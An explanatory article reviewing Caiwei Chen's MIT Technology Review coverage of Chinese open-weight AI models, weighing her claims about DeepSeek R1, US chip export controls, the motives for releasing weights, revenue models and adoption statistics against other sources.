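# Caiwei Chen's reporting on Chinese open-weight AI models

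## Chen's first report on DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Caiwei Chen covers China for MIT Technology Review, and much of her work there is about Chinese companies that let anyone download their AI models. She is from Xiangyang, studied in Beijing and Colorado, and has a master's degree in oral history from Columbia University. She wrote about the Chinese internet for Wired, Protocol, the South China Morning Post and others, and contributed to Chaoyang Trap, a newsletter about everyday life online in China. In May 2023 she became China reporter at Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West (Roush, 2023, *Rest of World hires Chen as China reporter*). *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* (Roush, 2025) announced on January 2, 2025 that she would start at the magazine the following week.

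Chen had been in the job for about two weeks when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou research company little known outside the AI industry, released a model named R1. Four days later, on January 24, the magazine published her article "How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions". The sanctions are US export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chen argued that the controls, which were meant to weaken Chinese companies, seemed to be pushing them to become more efficient, pool their resources and collaborate.

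### What DeepSeek released

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its o1 model to itself, which makes o1 a closed model. Customers can only send it requests, either in an app or through an API, which connects their software to a model that someone else runs. They usually pay by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word.

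R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing such models, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. DeepSeek also told users they could train other models on R1's outputs, which is called distillation.

The company's announcement called all this "fully open-source", and Chen used the term just as loosely. Strictly, an open-source release includes what an outsider would need to study and rebuild the system. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in an academic catalogue of AI models' openness, lists the weights as available but finds no training code in the repository. It finds little about the underlying model's training text beyond the total, 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. A developer can therefore run, inspect and adapt R1, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

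DeepSeek did publish its method. The company started from V3, a general model that it had released a month earlier, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer in the right format, and the training procedure then compared it with the rest of its group:

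$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ means that the attempt scored above the average for attempts at the same problem, and training makes the model more likely to write that way again. The model isn't given examples of reasoning to copy. The method also saves computing power because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each attempt is. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training on readable examples and human preferences to make R1.

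R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed slightly on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and badly on a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). The o1 scores came from OpenAI's reports because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble reaching its API from mainland China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also judged the two models on par.

Chen's article also highlighted six smaller versions that people could run on their own laptops. DeepSeek made them by training existing open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated by an intermediate version of R1. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and the largest is too big to run on most laptops.

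### The evidence in the article

Chen's most concrete evidence came from Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee. Wang told her that the company had reworked its training process to reduce the strain on its chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and capped at half the speed of its best products.

That May, DeepSeek's engineers gave the details in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The chip is the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100. The half speed applies to the links between chips, which carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 is also worse at high-precision arithmetic, which matters little for language models, but otherwise it calculates about as fast as the H100.

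Slow links are a problem because a large model does not fit on one chip. One common way of dividing it, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside every layer among several chips, which must then exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this in training and relied more on pipeline parallelism, in which each chip holds several consecutive layers and passes on results only after the last of them. It scheduled the work so that data moved between chips while they were calculating. It also fitted each server with eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost capacity.

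Wang was right that the controls shaped DeepSeek's engineering. This is the best evidence for Chen's thesis, but it supports only half of it. Engineers who work around a slow link between chips are recovering lost performance, and with H100s DeepSeek would have had less to recover.

Chen also cited a stockpile of Nvidia A100 chips, which the hedge fund High-Flyer, run by DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, had bought before the US banned their export to China. She gave two estimates of its size, more than 10,000 chips from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr and at least 50,000 from Dylan Patel of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek*, a news report on the UTS website, repeated the range and credited MIT Technology Review.

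It seems to rest on a mix-up. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with Liang, gives Patel's guess as 50,000 "Hopper GPUs". Hopper, the generation after the A100, includes the H100, the H800 and a later export model, the H20. The two figures are therefore for different chips, and both could be right. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the fleet had at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s.

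The type of chip matters because each is different evidence about the export controls. A100s from before October 2022 are evidence of almost nothing, because no ban reaches chips that a buyer already owns. The H800s were legal when Nvidia designed them, so they show that the first rules were badly written. Only the H100s would point to smuggling, and accounts of those conflict. A September 2025 Reuters story on CTV News says that US officials had told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. The story also reports DeepSeek's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, which it had used for preparatory experiments on a smaller model before training R1 on 512 H800s.

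Chen also quoted Liang, who had said in a July 2024 interview that Chinese companies might need up to four times the computing power to match the best results abroad. Liang attributed this to technique rather than to the sanctions. He estimated that China's best methods of building and training models need twice the computing power, and that less efficient use of data doubles it again. Chen correctly presented this as a handicap on top of the chip controls. It still counts against her thesis, because a company that needs four times the computing power suffers more from a shortage of chips. When the interviewer asked about funding, Liang said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

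Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, came closest to stating Chen's thesis. He told her that the controls had forced Chinese companies to be far more efficient with the computing power they had. He also expected a lack of computing power to lead to consolidation in the industry. That would be a form of pooling, but mergers caused by a chip shortage would be weak evidence of the industry's strength.

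### The reaction

Three days after the article appeared, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell 17% the same day. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported that the loss, close to $600 billion, was the largest one-day loss for any US company at that point. Fortune (2025) reported that technology stocks lost over $1 trillion in total. It also quoted Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, admitting that he and many others had misjudged China's ability to make such advances.

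Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at $2 an hour. As DeepSeek had said, the figure covers only the final, successful run. It leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. Training R1 from V3 added $294,000 by the same method, but DeepSeek didn't publish that number until September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of its paper. Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs, but Epoch AI found this suspicion implausible.

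OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If it had, part of the efficiency would not be due to clever work under sanctions. DeepSeek's researchers later told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they conceded that V3's web data would have included some AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but said that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked without it, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

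### Did the controls backfire?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. He had a stake in the matter because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. But part of his argument can be checked.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out some months after the leading US models and was, he estimates, about a factor of two behind them. Together, these two factors imply that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as they did, even if sanctions had no effect. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions to train. The fourfold rate is the weakest part of this calculation, but a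 somewhat slower rate would still account for most of the gap.

Amodei then denies that DeepSeek was short of chips. If it had 50,000 Hopper chips, that was within a factor of two or three of what he thought the big US companies had, and the export controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovations. The figures support him on the famous training run, which would have taken less than two weeks on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek. But he doesn't address the engineering DeepSeek did to cope with slow links between chips, which it would have had much less reason to do with unrestricted chips.

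His last point is that the controls were designed to stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need, not a few tens of thousands. On that view, R1 could not have shown whether the controls had worked or failed.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined more closely how DeepSeek got its chips. The 2022 rules barred chips only if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses, and the H800 took only minor redesign. Officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a compliant chip. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites former officials who said that the government had understood the problem by December 2022.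 The government closed the gap in October 2023. On this account, DeepSeek's success owes a good deal to a year in which the controls had little effect.

CSIS grants that scarcity steered Chinese companies towards particular kinds of efficiency, and then makes three objections to the idea that the controls spurred innovation:

- Every leading AI company was already chasing efficiency, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before there were any controls.
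- The argument never asks how far China would have got with unlimited chips.
- Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so those it did not sell to China went mostly to American buyers.

Only the second objection weakens Chen's article. Claiming that sanctions failed to weaken Chinese AI requires a comparison with how the industry would have done without them, and Chen doesn't make one. CSIS is also guessing when it calls it "entirely possible" that China would have been ahead. The third objection is about who leads the AI race and doesn't address whether scarcity made anyone inventive.

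CSIS also points to the days after R1's release, when DeepSeek's service kept failing and the company stopped taking new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that the company had too few chips to meet demand. That is plausible, and the controls would then have directly hurt the service, since inference (running a trained model to answer requests) needs chips too. CSIS also cites Liang's remark about needing two to four times the computing power as evidence of the penalty for using H800s, but the interview does not support that reading.

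John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) partly agreed with Chen. In a passage that CSET quotes, they wrote that limits on computing had "likely catalysed some of these innovations". Scarcity does seem to have pushed DeepSeek towards some of its techniques, and Chen saw this early. But her larger suggestion, that the controls were failing to weaken Chinese AI, went beyond what anyone could know four days after R1 came out.

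Liang was still complaining about hardware in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an account of leaked minutes from an investor meeting that month, he predicted that China would eventually break the chokehold on its chip supply. He also said that DeepSeek needed chips from the Chinese maker Huawei less than its rivals did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

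## Why Chinese companies publish their models

DeepSeek needed scarce chips and a skilled team to make R1, then released it for free. Zeyi Yang, who covered China for MIT Technology Review before Chen, also looked for the reasons behind such releases. Yang's article "Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI" came out in July 2024, six months before R1.

Several leading figures in Chinese AI were refusing that bet at the time. Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, the startup behind the Kimi models, had said in a March 2024 interview that publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational", and that it was laggards who might do so, to stir things up. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) quote the interview in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila. The head of the search company Baidu also prominently defended closed models.

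DeepSeek's release of R1 prompted other Chinese companies to publish their models. Baidu reversed its position and published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), attributes that reversal partly to competitive pressure from other open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, nearly every notable Chinese model of the year was open, and engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example.

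Chen's "Four Chinese AI startups to watch beyond DeepSeek" (February 2025) widened the subject from DeepSeek to the industry by covering Stepfun, Zhipu (now Z.ai), ModelBest and Infinigence AI. ModelBest makes small models for phones and other devices, and Infinigence AI gets chips from different makers to work together.

That November she debated the question "Is China about to win the race?" with John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times. Thornhill thought it looked like only a matter of time before China became the leading AI power. Chen was more interested in how Chinese companies coped with their limits. She repeated her January 2025 thesis and said open weights were another effect of the chip shortage. If she is right, open weights are partly a response to weakness, which makes them poor evidence for Thornhill's forecast.

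Chen explained the companies' motives most fully in two 2026 articles, "What's next for Chinese open-source AI" in February and "China's open-source bet" in April.

### Catching up, and being noticed

Chen wrote in February that after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies saw openness as the fastest way to close the gap with the United States. It would rally developers, spread the models and help China set standards.

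Publishing models saves Chinese laboratories money, according to the investor Kevin Xu, because they build on one another's models instead of each repeating the same work privately. For example, DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, compares the arrangement to a study group.

This explains why the industry gains, but an individual company could download its rivals' models, learn from them and keep its own closed. A company therefore needs some reward of its own for publishing.

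Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and chief scientist of ModelBest, told Chen that companies that release strong research build a reputation and get free publicity. The reaction to R1 supports this, since it brought DeepSeek more attention than advertising could have. A reputation also helps a company recruit researchers and raise money. The benefit probably shrinks as more companies publish, though, because another good open model is less surprising than R1 was.

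Liu also told Chen that open source had become "politically correct" among Chinese programmers, as a response to American dominance in closed systems. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had made a similar point in 2024, calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and saying it earned the company respect. Founders have an interest in describing their strategy this way. Still, engineers who want the respect of other engineers may well prefer an employer that publishes its models, which gives even a cynical employer a reason to publish.

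### Do open weights make up for scarce chips?

In April Chen added a motive that stems from the export controls. A company with few chips can run only a limited number of experiments. If it publishes a model, outside developers will test and adapt it and report problems, and their feedback makes up for some of the computing power the company lacks.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who had published a leading model after all by August 2025, does not seem to believe this. According to Kotasthane and colleagues' summary of a second interview, he said that releasing weights does not help to improve the base model, though it can bring in customers. His view deserves to be taken seriously because every request to a closed model passes through the developer's own servers, while the developer of an open model sees only what people running it elsewhere choose to report or publish. Releasing weights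 does bring in some outside feedback, but a company that wanted as much as possible would keep its model closed and make access cheap.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject a different argument about chips, that Chinese companies publish weights because they cannot serve enough customers themselves. Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and publishes the most models, while startups with much less computing power often tried to keep theirs closed. Meta published its Llama models without facing any export controls. This is strong evidence that a shortage of chips is not the main cause.

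Their other objection, that China has more inference capacity than it needs, is weaker. They also report that cloud providers have been under pressure to raise prices, which would be odd if there were a glut. The Alibaba example doesn't settle the question for DeepSeek and Z.ai, which according to Meinhardt and colleagues have no cloud or large-scale computing infrastructure of their own. These two companies benefit from letting others host their models.

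### The state's role

Chen reported in February that Tsinghua and other universities had begun to encourage open-source work. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, had released what she called a draft policy on rewarding such work. Universities might eventually count students' contributions on code-sharing sites, such as GitHub and its Chinese counterpart Gitee, towards academic credit. Meinhardt and colleagues describe what seems to be the same document more generally, as encouraging academic organisations to consider open-source contributions alongside measures such as publications.

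Such a policy could give Chinese companies more graduates who are used to working in the open. It cannot explain why the companies began publishing their models, because it came seven months after R1.

The Stanford brief traces official support for open-source AI to a 2017 national plan, but finds that the state has rarely subsidised open-weight developers directly. Instead, it has mostly helped them indirectly by training engineers, funding research and supporting data centre construction. Some local governments have begun to offer money to projects that work with open-source communities. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 drew attention. Since then, Beijing has made openness part of its diplomacy, presenting China as the country that shares AI while the United States restricts it.

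Others see this as more deliberate. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, calls China's approach "a coherent doctrine" rather than a second-best response to export controls. It describes two loops. In the first, adoption of open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. In the second, the use of open models in factories and logistics produces data for better models. Kotasthane and colleagues emphasise cheap capital. They cite provincial vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model, and compare the resulting price war to the overinvestment in solar panels and electric cars.

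Neither argument shows that the state chose openness. Vouchers for computing power help companies train closed models as much as open ones, so subsidies can explain why Chinese AI is cheap but not why the weights are public. Baidu did not release its models openly until June 2025, so any policy of open release that Beijing had before R1 was apparently not binding. The sequence of events better fits the Stanford account, in which companies started publishing for their own reasons and the government encouraged it after finding it useful. The Stanford group also warned that Beijing could quickly restrict open models after a serious accident or a security threat.

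### Who gets paid?

According to Chen's April article, the companies hope that adoption will later bring paid API use. A developer tries a model for free, builds a product on it and, as the product grows, pays the model's maker to run it. Yang Zhilin has given the example of a startup that trains a specialised legal agent on top of Kimi K2. Gu Yekai takes the same view in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, and writes that companies can earn money from cloud services, agent platforms and fine-tuning.

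Chinese developers can lose customers to other companies that host their models. bturtel points out in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that American companies such as DeepInfra and Cerebras run Chinese open-weight models in US data centres, and the Chinese developers earn nothing from it. The developers therefore have to compete on the price of their own models with hosts that have no training costs to recover. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million.

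Customers can also leave for a competing model. Linux and Android are the usual examples of open systems that have made money, but bturtel argues that people who chose them over Windows or iOS had to rewrite nearly everything, which gave them a strong reason to stay. Language models are easier to switch because they take instructions in ordinary language. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many competing models, changing the model can mean editing a single setting.

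A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own data must repeat the work if it switches, and an agent tested with one model may fail with another, so the blog goes too far in concluding that lock-in doesn't exist. Kotasthane and colleagues think lock-in is possible, but they don't find it hard enough yet to switch models to keep customers once the free ones are gone. They warn against treating the number of derivative models as proof of lock-in. Easy switching also helped Chinese companies gain users, since customers could leave OpenAI just as easily, but it makes those users harder to profit from.

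Alibaba has the strongest commercial reason to publish its models because it also sells computing power. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for AI, and therefore for training and inference in Alibaba's cloud. The company's cloud revenue rose 34% in the quarter to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that to developers who build on free Qwen models, but a general boom in AI would also have raised it, and they give no figure that separates the two. Tsai has also said that it is hard to make money from open source for companies that only develop models, a description that fits Moonshot and DeepSeek much better than Alibaba.

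The smaller companies have tried other approaches. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model, which brings Moonshot publicity but no payment. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, which want to keep their data in-house.

Two stock-market listings in Hong Kong in January 2026 gave a rare look at how much Chinese AI companies earn. In its prospectus, Z.ai reported revenue of about 191 million yuan and a loss of about 2.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. Roughly 85% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, not from its cloud service.

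MiniMax earned most of its money from consumer apps, which still brought in about 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its prospectus. The rest came from business customers, including those who paid for the API. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* had earlier put the company's annual recurring revenue at $70 million, from advertising and subscriptions in three products, including Talkie, an app in which people chat with AI characters. But the prospectus reported revenue of only about $30.5 million for all of 2024.

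So neither company went public on the strength of the business Chen describes, in which developers adopt free weights and later pay for the API. That business may have grown since, but in 2025 consumer subscriptions and installation work brought in more revenue. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face told Chen in February that the long-term future of open models depended on financial results. Wang thought companies were still enlarging the market and had yet to work out how each would secure a share.

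Investors can postpone the problem. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

### The forecast for 2026

Chen predicted in February that China's commitment to open source would continue. Wang, more cautiously, expected it to do so in the near term. For most of the companies she covers, it did:

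- **Moonshot** published Kimi K2.5 in January and later Kimi K3. By early November it had also put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.
- **Z.ai** published GLM-5 in February. Its GLM-5.3 was available for download by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).
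- **MiniMax** published M2.5 in February.
- **DeepSeek** published V4 in April.
- **Alibaba** published Qwen3.5 in February, but kept Qwen3-Max-Thinking (January) and Qwen3.6-Plus (April) closed.

Alibaba is the important exception. It gives away many good models but sells access to some of its best, much as Yang Zhilin said in 2024 that a sensible leader would. That also makes Alibaba a weaker example for Kotasthane and colleagues, who present it as the company with the most chips and the most open policy.

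The greater threat to Chen's forecast was that the Chinese government might restrict the models. In July, ChinaTechNews's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials led by the Ministry of Commerce had discussed restricting the most advanced models, both open and closed. Kotasthane and colleagues argued in August that restrictions would make sense for China only once the industry had consolidated, foreign users depended on Chinese cloud services, and further open releases no longer had strategic value. They expected the first limits around late 2028.

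The first rules came two months later. On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, and in the meantime required companies to register before exporting any of them. Stan reported that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had posted the criteria for large models: more than $10^{26}$ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or capabilities among the world's top ten. The rules would ban the export of any model trained on what China classes as "core data".

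The ministry made the controls lighter for open source. In answers that CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) published the same day, the ministry's spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they filed, and that the controls would not cover technology that was already public. Within a week, according to the CCTV-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad.

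Kimi K3.1 Pro was a harder test of Chen's forecast. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, well above the proposed size limit, and Moonshot released the weights while the ministry was still collecting comments on the draft. People's Daily celebrated the release on November 27. Beijing had evidently not turned against open weights, and Chen's forecast remained correct through the end of the year.

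The draft changes the incentives slightly. A company that publishes the weights of a restricted model has to apply for a licence, but the rules don't cover a company that offers the model to foreigners only through an API or an app. If officials slowed those approvals, keeping a model closed would become the easier way to reach customers abroad.

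## How the models spread among developers, 2025 to 2026

In January 2026 Chen predicted that more Silicon Valley apps would "quietly ship on top of Chinese open models". This is hard to check, because a company that downloads a model's weights doesn't have to tell the model's developer or its own customers. Chen's evidence that use of Chinese models was growing came from downloads, derivative models (new models that people make by adapting a published one), traffic on OpenRouter and an investor's estimate. None of these is a direct count of apps.

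### Downloads

Chen reported that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of 15.86% for American ones. The numbers come from Hugging Face's download logs, which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also ignored models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

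Individuals with no listed affiliation had the largest share of downloads, 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Some of these groups repackage companies' models so that they run on ordinary computers. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than all American developers together. Those downloads are counted under the group, not under whoever trained the original model. The figures also include image and speech models. The gap of about one percentage point between China and the United States is therefore weak evidence of whose language models people were running.

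*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only language models, about 1,500 of them, and found a much wider gap. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. But the report counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same small model for each automated test adds a download every time.

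This probably overstates the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 942 million of the Chinese total. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, which removes most of the repeats but covers an earlier period, DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share (9.6% to 4.6%). Neither method captures heavy use by a large business, which may download a model once and run it on its own servers for years.

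One of Chen's download figures has the wrong date. In her February 2026 article, Chen wrote that Qwen had passed 600 million downloads by September 2024. Lambert and Brand counted only 97 million for all the Chinese models they tracked as of March 2025, and 325 million for Qwen that September. If Chen's date were right, Qwen would also have hardly grown in over a year, since a January 2026 report put its total at 700 million. Chen probably meant September 2025, when a broader count of Qwen models than Lambert and Brand's could have reached 600 million.

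### Why developers adapt Qwen

Chen also cited the ATOM project's finding that Qwen was the basis of over 40% of new derivative models, against 15% for Meta's Llama. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, Qwen's share had risen to 69% and Llama's had fallen to 11%. Chinese models as a whole had 70%, so nearly all of China's lead in derivatives came from one company's models. Luong put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000 in March.

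These counts rely on a label that people attach when they upload an adapted model, and Lambert and Brand include any model with more than five downloads. A student's weekend experiment can therefore count as much as a successful product. The counts also leave out models that companies adapt and keep private, which would include those behind many commercial apps.

Qwen suits adaptation largely because it comes in so many sizes. Many developers adapt a model with a technique called low-rank adaptation. They leave a table of weights $W$ as it is and train a small correction to it:

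$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. $B$ can be 4,096 by 8 and $A$ 8 by 4,096, so together they have about 65,500 numbers to train, 0.4% as many as $W$. The original weights must still fit in memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a good graphics card can hold. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server with several data-centre chips even at one byte per weight.

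A developer who wants to sort customer complaints can start with a tiny Qwen model and move to a larger one only if it makes too many mistakes. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models. Licensing helps too. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the permissive Apache 2.0 licence became close to the default for Chinese open models after R1, and that companies could use a familiar licence more easily than one written for a particular model.

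Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models in each size class, from May 2026, has Qwen models in every class. But American models lead four of the seven:

| Weights | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 108 million | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B (Alibaba) | 206.8 million | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 152.4 million | 4 |
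| 10–50 billion | GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 68.3 million | 4 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 21.6 million | 3 |
| 100–250 billion | GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 37.8 million | 4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 million | 1 |

Small models dominate the national totals, since those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of all downloads. To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads $D$ by the tenth-highest figure $C_{10}$ in its size class $b$ at the same age $t$:

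$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

After 180 days, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. American companies published fewer open models than Chinese companies did, but developers wanted some of the American models.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures show how much a model is used, unlike download counts, though they cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter. Chen wrote that Chinese open models had nearly 30% of its usage in some weeks, which describes the best weeks and not the average. Lambert and Brand's figure for January 2026 is 72.7%, but they count only the ten most used open models. Leaving out closed models such as Claude may account for most of the difference.

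In the week to November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, and six of its nine most used models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, while the three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, the weekly total was 7.18 trillion, and MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

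Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reported that Western models still led on OpenRouter by money spent. In the category of writing code to a specification, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon 6.4%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed almost a third of all tokens on the platform that week but took only 5.2% of spending in this category. Developers seem to send cheap models a lot of work and pay more for difficult tasks.

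OpenRouter is also an unusual sample because it leaves out requests that go straight to a developer's own API and models that companies run themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it because the users are a limited group and the figures overrepresent models that lack an API elsewhere. The rankings can change quickly too. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months, and a single Xiaomi model's share rose from zero to 27.2% within about a month of its release.

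### What Casado's 80% means

The investor's estimate came from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* quotes him telling The Economist, "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." The firm's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* clarifies that the 80% applies to developers already building with open-source tools.

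Other writers dropped that condition. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applied the number to all new AI startups. To get a figure for all startups, the 80% has to be multiplied by the share $s$ that use open models in the first place:

$$\text{share using Chinese open models} = 0.8 \times s$$

If a quarter of startups use open models, the share of all startups using Chinese ones is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\%$. If half do, it is 40%. It reaches 80% only if every startup uses an open model. The quarter and the half are illustrative, but the headline is wrong for any realistic figure.

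Even the 80% figure is one investor's impression of the companies he meets, and his firm, a16z, wants Washington to support American open models. A startup that uses Qwen may also use Llama or send its hardest requests to Claude, so the figure doesn't mean that only 20% use American open models.

### Governments

Singapore's national AI programme gave Alibaba a prominent public customer. AI Singapore had built earlier versions of SEA-LION, its family of language models for Southeast Asia, on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Singapore, a close partner of the United States, could adapt the model and run it without sending any data to Alibaba.

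Malaysia is a much weaker example and should not count as a government's adoption of DeepSeek. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. The trade ministry then said that the project belonged to a private company and that the government had not endorsed it.

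### Did censorship put developers off?

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that censorship has largely not held Chinese models back abroad, although many observers expected it to when Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in 2023. This is probably partly because most commercial work has nothing to do with Chinese politics. For example, a model that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown can still summarise a complaint about a holiday rental.

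Open weights also let users try to remove the censorship. DeepSeek's app can filter its model's output, but anyone who runs the weights elsewhere avoids that filter and is left only with the censorship the model learned in training.

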